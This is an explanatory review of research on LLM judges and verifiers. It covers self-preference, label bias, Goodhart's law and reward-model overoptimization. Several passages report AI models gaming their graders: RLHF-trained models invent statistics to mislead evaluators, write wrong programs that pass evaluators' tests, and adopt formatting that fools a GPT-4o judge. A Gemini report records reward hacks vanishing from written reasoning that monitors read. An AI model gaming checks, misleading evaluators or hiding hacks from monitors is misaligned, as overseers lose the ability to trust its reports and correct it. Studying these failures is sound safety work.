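A judge usually reads an answer's content as well as its style, and weak generators often make errors it can spot, such as contradictions or wrong sums. Zhou and colleagues examined how verifiers' performance changes as generators stop making such errors. They used 15 models, the smallest with 2 billion parameters and the strongest including GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. Each model answered 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 questions requiring reasoning about short texts, then verified all the other models' answers.

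To compare generators fairly, the researchers measured the true negative rate only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts. For each problem, they gave the verifier one wrong answer from each generator. This way, a stronger generator's errors couldn't look harder to detect just because they came from harder problems.

The true negative rate fell steeply as generators improved. When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics, it rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The same trend appeared in all three subjects and for nearly all verifiers. Verifiers accepted most correct answers from every generator, and slightly more from stronger ones.

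Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to a change in the errors. They used GPT-4.1-mini to check 98,782 wrong answers for three surface errors: contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual mistakes, and failure to give a final answer. These errors became less common as generators improved.

In one of their examples, two people each choose at random from the first six primes, and the problem is to find the probability that the sum is even, which is 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that an even and an odd prime give an odd sum, but later counted that case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. When Qwen2.5-72B checked this answer, it noticed the contradiction, worked out 13/18 and rejected the answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both people choose 2, but its reasoning was otherwise consistent and led to 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted that answer, even though it had solved the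 problem correctly when checking Llama-3.1-8B's.

### What an acceptance is worth

Likelihood ratios show the effect on a judge's verdict most clearly. Suppose half of each generator's answers are correct and the verifier accepts 95% of the correct ones.

| Generator | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | Accepted answers that are correct | Rejected answers that are correct |
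|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 2.97 | 75% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83% | 1.14 | 53% | 23% |

When the verifier accepts an answer, the probability that the answer is correct rises from 50% to 75% for the weaker generator, but only to 53% for the stronger one. Rejections remain informative for both, but the verifier rejects few of the stronger generator's answers.

This isn't a reason to trust the stronger generator less, because it will usually be right more often to begin with. If 90% of its answers were correct, 91% of those the verifier accepted would be, so the verifier would add almost nothing. Even the answers it rejected would be correct 73% of the time.

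Filtering helps weaker generators more. On one set of mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap fell to 2.5 points.

The fall from 68% to 17% measures how hard the errors are to detect, not how much the verifier relied on style. Qwen3-32B's wrong answers differed from Llama-3.1-8B's in content as well as style, and a subtle mistake is hard to find even in clumsy prose. The instructions also told verifiers to disregard length and formatting, though they may not have done so. Isolating style would require giving a verifier the same mistake in different styles, as RM-Bench did for reward models.

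Marking errors could also account for some of the fall. If a reference answer is wrong, or software fails to recognise a correct answer in an unusual form, more of the answers marked wrong will actually be correct when the generator is strong, and a verifier will be right to accept them. The researchers rechecked answers marked wrong using further software and two language models, which should have reduced this problem but not removed it.

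### Whether the pattern holds for newer models

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with a much larger verifier, Qwen3-235B, and when they told a verifier to solve each problem before judging the answer. Two verifiers that reason at length were better at catching errors on easier problems, but they still missed more of the stronger generators' errors than of the weaker generators'.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) repeated the comparison on very difficult mathematics with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model judged individual steps in solutions by all three. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest, and its errors were the easiest for all three to identify. As a verifier, it marked nearly every step correct and could not identify the stronger models' errors. The trend therefore holds for much stronger models than those in the original study, although developers have since replaced these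 too.

Each of these experiments tests the same verifier on generators of different strengths. If verifiers improve as fast as generators, the true negative rate may not fall over time. It is most likely to fall when a developer keeps an old verifier while the generator improves, which can happen during training.

The acceptance rate for correct answers, assumed to be 95%, can also vary with the difficulty of the problem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers' mistakes, reports that one verifier rejected 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often work out their own solution for comparison, so on hard problems they may reject a correct answer because their own is wrong.

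Almost all these rates come from fixed collections of answers. During training, the generator keeps changing and may learn to produce the errors its verifier misses. *Checking the Checkers* suggests that tests on fixed answers may understate how often this happens, but notes that nobody has measured it directly during reinforcement learning.

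## Whether knowing or recognising the author helps a judge

Some models are right much more often than others, so knowing which model wrote an answer can be stronger evidence of correctness than the answer's wording. Knowing the author helps most when the judge can't check the answer well, but it also leads the judge to accept the better author's mistakes. Language models acting as judges often choose their own wrong answers over another model's correct ones, though researchers disagree about how much authorship explains this.

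### When the author's record should decide

Suppose generator A correctly answers 90% of a certain kind of question, generator B correctly answers 60%, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, A alone is right on 36 and B alone on 6. If a judge knows that exactly one of their two answers is correct, the odds are 6 to 1 that it is A's. By comparison, in *Wrong with Confidence*, a hedge changed the odds by a factor of about two.

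Suppose the judge can also check the answers, but its check picks out the correct one only 75% of the time. When the check favours B, the odds still favour A by 2 to 1 (6 divided by the check's likelihood ratio of 3), so the judge should choose A whatever the check shows. It will be right in 36 of the 42 cases, compared with about 32 if it followed the check, but wrong in all six cases where B is right. The check should override A's record only if it is right more than six times in seven (about 86%), and a judge with a perfect check would not need the record.

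A judge that relies on the record in this way makes good choices, but someone who already knows the record learns nothing new from its verdicts. The judge also fails in the cases where a second opinion would be most useful.

A's record also has to come from cases like the ones being judged. A's 90% accuracy may not hold in another subject. And if people consult the judge only when A's answer looks doubtful, A will be right less than 90% of the time in the cases the judge sees.

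### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

Developers often have a model compare its own answer with another model's. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested whether models that favour their own answers are right to do so. They used tasks with verifiable answers: 500 mathematics problems from the MATH500 benchmark, 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge from MMLU, and a set of programming problems. Eleven models each judged their own answers against those of the same seven comparison models, ranging from the very small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o.

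The judge saw the question and two unnamed answers, and either chose one or declared a tie. In the main experiment, it had to respond at once, without reasoning first. The researchers asked twice, reversing the order of the answers, and recorded a tie if the judge chose a different answer each time. To measure whether a preference was justified, they kept only the cases where exactly one of the two answers was right. They then calculated two figures for each judge and opponent:

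legitimate self-preference = cases where the judge chose its own correct answer / cases where it chose its own answer

harmful self-preference = cases where the judge chose its own wrong answer / cases where its own answer was wrong

Qwen2.5-72B's self-preference on MATH500 was about 97% legitimate, averaged over the seven opponents. But when its answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it chose its own 86% of the time.

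Both figures can be high because they have different denominators. Suppose a judge always picks its own answer, and that answer is correct in 90 of 100 cases. Its self-preference is 90% legitimate and 100% harmful, even if it reads neither answer. A high legitimate share therefore doesn't show that a judge checked the answers. The judge may just be better at generating answers than the models it was compared with.

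Llama-3.3-70B had nearly the same legitimate share on MATH500 as Qwen2.5-72B, but a very different harmful one:

| Judge | Legitimate | Harmful | Correct choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks its own answer (example) | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | about 97% | 86% | 92% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | about 96% | 34% | 82% |

Qwen2.5-72B made more correct choices overall, since its own answers were usually right and it usually chose them. It is the better judge for someone who wants the best available answer, but Llama-3.3-70B was much less likely to choose its own answer when that answer was wrong.

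Chen and colleagues also found that better generators were better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three benchmarks. But every comparison they used to measure judging included the judge's own answer. A judge that always picked its own answer would become more accurate as its answers improved, so some correlation would appear even if no model checked anything.

Harmful self-preference also tended to rise with ability. On MATH500, it rose from 57.5% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested to 86% for the largest, Qwen2.5-72B. Chen and colleagues contrast the 86% with the 55% of all comparisons in which Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer. That contrast exaggerates the bias, because the 55% includes questions that both models answered correctly, where a tie was a sensible verdict.

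The 86% rate also varies by opponent. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer every time against five of the seven, but only about half the time against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small.

### Comparing the judge's mistakes with other models' mistakes

A judge may choose its own wrong answer because it recognises its own work, or because it makes the same mistake again when judging. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) adds a control to separate these explanations. For each question on which the judge's answer was worse than the opponent's, the judge also compared the opponent's answer with answers to the same question from other models, called proxies, that were also worse than the opponent's.

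If s is the probability that the judge votes for an answer over the opponent's, the judge's surplus preference for itself is the average over these questions of

s(judge's own inferior answer) − s(proxy's inferior answer)

A judge that is equally likely to favour a wrong answer whoever wrote it has a surplus of zero.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, including Chen and colleagues'. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. They attribute the rest to judges' uncertainty about questions they had failed to answer well themselves. On average, the control reduced measured self-preference by 98.8% on MATH500 and by between 68% and 89% on code, translation, instruction-following and truthfulness. On MMLU, 7 of the 11 judges still showed a statistically significant amount of self-preference beyond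 the control.

Judges differed widely around these averages. Several models had a negative surplus on MATH500, meaning that they favoured the proxies' wrong answers over their own, which offset the surplus of models that favoured themselves. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1%, and 20.0 points of this remained after the control. (The 54.1% is lower than Chen and colleagues' 86%, probably in part because it is an average of probabilities over cases, whereas they counted verdicts and averaged over opponents.) This result comes from only 20 cases, but the same model had a surplus of 19.3 points on MMLU and 10.3 on code.

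Some of what the control removed also seems to be confident error rather than uncertainty. In the few cases where Mistral-7B was right and Qwen2.5-72B was wrong, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answer an average probability of 99.6%. Its surplus was only 4.9 points, so it gave the proxies' wrong answers about 95% and would have accepted the same mistake from almost anyone.

Agreement with a particular final answer doesn't fully explain the remaining surplus. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test using only proxies that had made the same error as the judge, Qwen2.5-72B's surplus fell from about 13 points to 8, averaged over mathematics, factual questions and code. Something in its own explanations or code apparently still influenced its judgments.

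The control changes the explanation for the harm but not its size, since a wrong answer harms the user just as much if the judge would also have accepted it from another model. The explanation affects the remedy, because hiding the author can help a judge that favours its own work but not one that can't detect the mistake.

### Using the author's identity to choose the judge

If a judge tends to repeat its own mistakes, a developer who knows which model wrote an answer can ask a different model to check it. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied this with 37 models and nine sets of problems, ranging from Sudoku to social science. The verifier saw one answer at a time and accepted or rejected it. They measured

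verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

A verifier that accepts everything has a gain of zero, however good the generator is. Merely trusting a strong author therefore earns no credit under this measure, whereas it does under the legitimate share.

Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. Models that solved more problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Lu and colleagues found that gains shrank as the verifier's and generator's own solutions became more similar.

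Some of the advantage of checking across families may have other causes. Many of the other models a strong verifier checks are weaker, and Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models' errors are easier to catch. Strong models may also gain less from checking their own answers because they have already checked them while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek family, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models.

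### Recognising the author from the writing

The judges in Chen and colleagues' experiment saw no names, so any preference based on authorship had to come from the answers themselves. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested whether judges were responding to their own writing style. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices, then each judged its own answers against the others'.

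The researchers separately asked each judge which of two answers it had written. When the judge's own answer was wrong, identifying an answer as its own was correlated with choosing it (r = 0.63). After the researchers replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, judges less often recognised their own answers or chose them when they were wrong. The same edits had much less effect when a judge compared two other models' answers, so the edits hadn't simply made the answers worse.

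Mahbub and Feng next had the judge paraphrase the opponent's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Self-preference rose, though it should have fallen further if style were its only cause. They concluded that, once the styles matched, judges chose the answer they agreed with. Paraphrasing may also have weakened some of the opponents' explanations.

In another test, the researchers swapped the explanations, attaching the judge's to the opponent's correct choice and the opponent's to the judge's wrong choice. The three stronger judges became more likely to pick the correct choice, but only because the researchers had attached familiar writing to it.

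Recognising its own writing could still help a judge if it chose its own answers about as often as they were right. But DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 73% of comparisons and was right in only 66%, while the weaker models chose their own answers too rarely.

Recognition probably accounts for only part of the harm on this task. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same kind of questions, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had no positive surplus. Llama-4-Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3%, and 6.5 points of that remained after the control.

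### Whether reasoning before the verdict helps

If a judge chooses its own wrong answer because it hasn't noticed the mistake, giving it time to reason might help. Chen and colleagues found that writing out reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference on MATH500 for all five judges they tested. The reduction was smaller on MMLU, perhaps because a judge can't work out a fact it doesn't know. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which reason at greater length, generally did even better. But these were different models judging different answers of their own, so the length of the reasoning may not explain the whole improvement.

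Roytburg and colleagues tested the same five judges against proxies and found inconsistent effects. These are the two sets of results on MATH500:

| Judge | Harmful self-preference, no reasoning | Harmful self-preference, with reasoning | Surplus over proxies, no reasoning | Surplus over proxies, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 22.8% | −4.7 | −7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.3% | 21.2% | −3.8 | 4.4 |
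| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 19.3% | 9.4 | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5% | 27.0% | −2.8 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0% | 56.2% | 12.4 | 8.3 |

Both sets of results could be right, because reasoning can reduce harmful self-preference while increasing the surplus. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of its own wrong answers and 60% of the proxies' wrong answers. If reasoning lowers these rates to 30% and 10%, the judge accepts far fewer wrong answers, but its surplus rises from 0 to 20 points.

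That doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Even before subtracting the control, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning barely lowered Qwen2.5-7B's preference for its own wrong answers, from 49.7% to 46.6%, and raised Qwen2.5-14B's from 35.7% to 45.9%. Chen and colleagues counted a tie as not choosing the judge's own answer, so some of their improvement may have come from judges declaring more ties. Roytburg and colleagues had far more cases with reasoning than without it, so their figures for the two conditions don't cover the same questions.

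On MMLU, their results are more favourable to reasoning than their description suggests. They describe a rise in self-preference, and the probability that judges assigned to their own wrong answers rose for four of the five. But the surplus fell for all five, for example from 23.3 to 9.7 points for Llama-3.3-70B. On code, it fell for four of the five. The evidence that reasoning can increase a judge's preference for its own work therefore comes mainly from the mathematics problems.

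### Changing only the label

Researchers can use a label to tell the judge who wrote an answer, and can change the label without changing the answer. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash choose between pairs of answers to everyday questions and pairs of short stories. People had written all the texts. Some labels attributed them to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source, and others dated them to 1950 or 2025.

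The researchers gave every first answer one label and every second answer another, then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was labelled as an expert's and the second as from an unknown source, but 44% of the time after the swap. Dates had a larger effect. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled as newer and 42% when it was labelled as older. The largest difference between the human and language-model labels was 22 points, for Gemini-2.5-Flash judging stories. Some other shifts were three or four points, which is too small to be confident about with 100 pairs.

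The judges' explanations never mentioned the labels and instead gave reasons such as clarity and completeness. The prompt asked for only a brief explanation, which may partly explain the omission. But someone who read such an explanation would think the verdict was based on content. If they then gave the answer extra credit because an expert wrote it, they would count the label twice.

The researchers had assigned these labels by position, so the labels carried no information. Changing a verdict because of them could make it more accurate only by luck. But the judges could not have known this, and an expert's answer to a factual question is often more likely to be correct. The experiment shows that labels influence judges, but it does not show that judges should ignore accurate labels.

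In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. Each model rated every statement under ten conditions, including no source, "a person", "an LLM" and people of particular nationalities, giving 192,000 ratings in total. Attributing a statement to "a person" or "an LLM" changed average agreement by less than one percentage point compared with giving no source.

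Nationality mattered more. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement fell by 6.18 points when the source was "a person from China", and by 24.43 points for statements about international relations. It rated its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that the statement conflicted with the One-China principle. Germani and Spitale suggest that the models judged statements by the views expected from the source. Every statement appeared with every label, so the labels carried no information about which statements were better. The ratings measured how much the models agreed with a statement, not whether it was correct.

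People respond to labels as well. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants gave commenters an average trust rating of 3.69 when their comments were labelled as human-written and 2.93 when they were labelled as AI-written. When the comments contained fallacies, participants also rated their logic higher under the human label.

A judge may also respond to being told that the work is its own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested this with ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To remove differences in writing style, they had each model choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, and had the judges score the selections on a seven-point scale. They then paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. The judge scored each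 selection twice more, once labelled as its own and once labelled as another language model's.

The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points relative to the other label, and the effect was positive for all ten judges. Who actually wrote the text had no detectable effect. In a second experiment, with research proposals rewritten in a uniform style, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1. Again, the labels carried no information about quality, because each was false half the time and the researchers had matched the items by the judge's own scores.

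Outside such an experiment, a judge whose own work was usually better could have reason to favour it. But these judges don't seem to have based the adjustment on how good their own work had been. Without labels, Grok 4.3 had given its own selections an average of 3.68 and other models' selections 4.35, yet it scored selections higher when told they were its own. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had rated its own selections 0.9 points lower than other models' without labels, yet its scores differed more between the two labels than any other judge's. Chae and colleagues did not test tasks with verifiable answers, where a judge might rely less on the label because it could check the content.

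## What training against a judge does to style cues

When developers train a generator on a judge's verdicts, the generator adapts to whatever the judge rewards. The incentive view predicts that style cues will then become unreliable, and the evidence mostly supports this. Training can spread a rewarded style to wrong answers and make their errors harder to spot. But it can also improve the answers if the generator has no easier way to get favorable verdicts than answering correctly.

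### How a rewarded style spreads

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates several answers to a question, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. If the judge rewards careful presentation, a carefully presented wrong answer scores as high as a carefully presented correct one, and training makes both more likely.

Presentation is usually easier to change than correctness, because the same headings and tidy layout suit almost any question, while each kind of question requires its own knowledge. Hard questions also give training few chances to reward correctness. Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a question that it gets right 1% of the time, and it presents 40% of its wrong answers carefully. All eight answers will be wrong 92% of the time, but about 98% of the time the eight will include both carefully and carelessly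 presented answers. Even a judge that gives correctness more weight than presentation will then mostly reward presentation.

In the example of 1,000 answers, 600 were correct, and 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones were carefully presented. Suppose a judge accepts every carefully presented answer and rejects the rest, and training on its verdicts changes only the presentation. The reward doesn't depend on correctness, so carelessly presented answers become carefully presented at the same rate whether they are right or wrong.

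| | Before training | Halfway | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts | 64% | 82% | 100% |
| Answers that are correct | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Accepted answers that are correct | 75% | 66% | 60% |
| Wrong answers the judge rejects | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Likelihood ratio of careful presentation | 2 | 1.29 | 1 |

The judge hasn't changed, but it has gone from rejecting most wrong answers to rejecting none. A developer who watched only the acceptance rate would think the policy was improving steadily.

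### Picking the best of several answers

A developer can also use a judge without changing the generator, by sampling N answers to each question and returning the one the judge likes best. Suppose the judge in the example returns a careful answer whenever there is one. The chance that the returned answer is correct is

0.75 × (1 − 0.36^N) + 0.33 × 0.36^N

The selected answer is correct 60% of the time with one sample, 70% with two and 74% with four, and never more than 75%. Picking the best of N uses the correlation between care and correctness without changing it, because the generator still writes the same way. The gain disappears if the cue only reflects how hard the question is, as in the earlier example of hesitant answers.

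Reinforcement learning could reach the same 75% if it only made the policy's existing careful answers more common. The table shows the other extreme, in which the policy learns to present any answer carefully. Real training can do some of both, so accuracy may rise for a while even though the judge rewards only style.

### The four forms of Goodhart's law

The failure in the table is an instance of Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed, while writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its link with the goal. Here the goal is correctness and the proxy is the judge's score.

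The regressional form comes from noise. If a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus random error, the answer with the highest score probably owes some of that score to luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and considers this the easiest form to beat, since Bayes' theorem shows how far to discount a high score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the discount for the case where quality and error are independent and normally distributed. With both measured from their averages, it is

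expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average has an expected quality 1 point above average. Each further point of score adds half a point of expected quality, so this form makes optimization less useful but never harmful.

In the extremal form, optimization produces answers unlike those in which the correlation was found. Gao and colleagues imagine a reward model whose training data contain only cases where longer answers are better. The model learns to always score longer answers higher, and the policy writes answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. In other experiments, they saw policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

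The causal form arises when raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal, because another factor caused both. Gao and colleagues again use length as their example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to favour length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no more informative. In the running example, careful presentation fits this form if the generator's competence produces both care and correctness. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest case is a teacher who alters students' marks, which changes the measure without teaching the students anything.

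In the adversarial form, an agent with its own goals exploits the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" here, named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. A policy trained for a judge's approval resembles the breeders because the developer gave it the incentive. But they say the usual cobra effect works by manipulating the measure, as in the causal form. Style therefore belongs mainly under the causal form, whether or not the policy counts as an agent.

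These forms differ in how much harm they can do. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where optimizing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that which one holds depends on how often the measure and the goal differ enormously (the tail of the gap between them). When such gaps are common enough, the highest scores can come mostly from the gap. The running example is a weak case, since accuracy stays at 60%.

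### When more optimization lowers quality

Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as optimization continues. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold score. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy's answers against each small model.

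The gold score rose at first and then fell, although the small model's score kept rising. The pattern held both for reinforcement learning and for picking the best of N. To describe it, the researchers used a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original policy's. For the best of N, this divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N. They found that these formulas fitted the change in gold score:

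best of N: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β ln d)

The constants α and β describe the initial gain and the later loss, and differ between methods and reward models. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Because the divergence grows slowly with N, reaching that point can take many samples. If the peak came at N = 100, the formula implies that the gain would be gone at about 5 million samples, far more than the 60,000 the researchers tested. For reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

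Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than picking the best of N did for the same gain, but its gold score also peaked higher, so the shorter distance doesn't make best of N the better method. Reward models that were larger or had more training data gave better gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller one's.

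Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form, as the policy's answers moved away from those the reward model had learned from. They reason that ordinary noise could not have caused a fall. The experiment shows that a judge's score can keep rising after the answers have started to get worse, but it didn't isolate style or show which features of the answers were responsible. The gold score also came from another reward model and didn't measure correctness.

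### Human errors before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train two small models that are now old, Llama-2-7B for questions about long passages and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming.

For each question about a passage, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, who could see the passage, each had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. None of the evaluators or students knew whether an answer came from before or after training.

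The researchers used two reward models for the passages, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' responses. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Training reward | Judging errors, before | Judging errors, after | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
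|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators' approval rates rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the models' accuracy hardly improved. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. If half of the answers were correct both before and after training, the likelihood ratio of an approval fell from about 1.35 to 0.74, so approval became evidence against an answer. This estimate is rough because the approval rates for wrong answers come only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

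Evaluators used the full three minutes on passages at both stages, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the result.

Training changed more than the policies' style. Their arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and included invented evidence that evaluators found more convincing. In one case, an evaluator cited the trained model's made-up statistics as a reason for agreeing. An invented statistic is content that evaluators could check, although three minutes is a short time to check it against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. Consistency is also partly a matter of content. The result therefore shows that training can make wrong answers more persuasive, but not how much of the persuasion comes from style.

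The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow. This is the opposite of careful presentation, but the reward depended only on tests, so nothing discouraged it. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program had to rely on their own tests, and the trained model's wrong programs often passed them. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program passed 58.3%. This case suggests that the stronger form of Goodhart's law can apply to individual answers even when average correctness barely changes.

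Wen and colleagues also point out that developers who spot-check a few answers are human evaluators too, and could be misled in the same way.

### A formatting style that persuaded GPT-4o

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a clearer example of the effect of presentation. Su trained four small models with each of four mixtures of rewards, for 16 runs in all. For one of the rewards, GPT-4o compared a model's answers with the reference answers in HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. Having the reference answers should have made GPT-4o's task much easier than a verifier's.

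One run trained Qwen3-4B on this reward alone. After about 400 uneventful steps, the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct jumped from about 5% to about 95% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that Su kept out of training. The same thing happened on HotpotQA.

Su checked a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA answers from the end of training to see whether they contained the reference answer. GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of this sample, far below the 95% on the training curve, and Su doesn't explain the difference. Only 6.7% of the answers contained the reference, slightly fewer than before training. The percentages correspond to these counts:

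| Out of 150 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Contained the reference answer | 12 | 10 |
| Judged correct | 8 | 47 |
| Judged correct without containing it | 1 | 40 |

If an answer counts as correct when it contains the reference, GPT-4o accepted 1 of the model's 138 wrong answers before training and 40 of 140 after. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance fell from about 80 to 2.5. The counts are small and a correct answer may not match the reference's wording, but neither problem could explain a change this large. Random variation in the judge's verdicts doesn't explain it either, since GPT-4o gave nearly all of the trained model's answers the same verdict in five repeated runs.

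The trained model had started using headings, bullet points, bold text and sections labelled "Key context". On HotpotQA, 59% of its answers had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run. To test whether this style affected acceptance, Su had GPT-4o reformat the answers without changing their content, then judge them again. The original model's acceptance rate on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and two other policies that hadn't adopted the style gained about as much.

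Reformatting had a less consistent effect on the policy that had adopted the style. Its acceptance rate fell by 4 points on HotpotQA but rose by 10 on SimpleQA, and it fell on both when Su used a different model to reformat the answers. Su concludes that the policy had already settled on a style close to the one the judge accepts most often, but the 10-point rise doesn't fit that conclusion well. GPT-4o may also have corrected some answers while reformatting them. The "Key context" sections often contained made-up information, so the policy, like the ones Wen and colleagues trained, was adding false claims as well as formatting.

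None of the other 15 runs behaved this way, including three that trained the same model on other mixtures of rewards. So a policy won't always exploit a judge's bias towards formatting. It has to produce the style by chance before training can reward it, which may be why the scores stayed flat for so long and then rose so fast. Su later replaced the judge's long instructions with a five-line prompt and hasn't seen the problem since, in many more runs. The new prompt may have fixed the problem, but because it appeared in only one of the original 16 runs, its absence since then could also be luck.

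### Training on written reasoning

Training can also weaken a cue that warns of a bad answer. When models reward hack, meaning they score well without doing the task as intended, they often mention it in their reasoning, which helps developers notice.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), uses a small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate the effect of training on a model's written reasoning. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during the run, while features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks missing from the model's written reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

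Someone counting mentions of hacking would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half. The absence of a mention also became weaker evidence that a solution was legitimate. If legitimate solutions never mention hacking, the likelihood ratio in favor of legitimacy when there is no mention fell from 8.9 (1/0.112) to 2.7 (1/0.364).

In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that training on the reasoning caused the change in wording. The comparison covers only the wording, so this training may not be why hacking increased. The words still had some use after the training, since the reasoning mentioned most hacks even at the end.

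Google says it avoids training its models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning, or using the monitors' output as a training signal. A commentary on the report, *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*, suggests that policies like this have so far kept training from doing much damage to monitoring, but that indirect pressure may be one of several reasons monitoring is still getting harder.

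### When training improves the answers

Training against a judge can also make answers better. In an additional experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the same kinds of model for choosing the right answer about a passage or for passing every available test of a program. Correctness improved, and evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose much less than under the original rewards. The explanations on the passage task were generally unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure, because persuasive explanations earned no extra reward.

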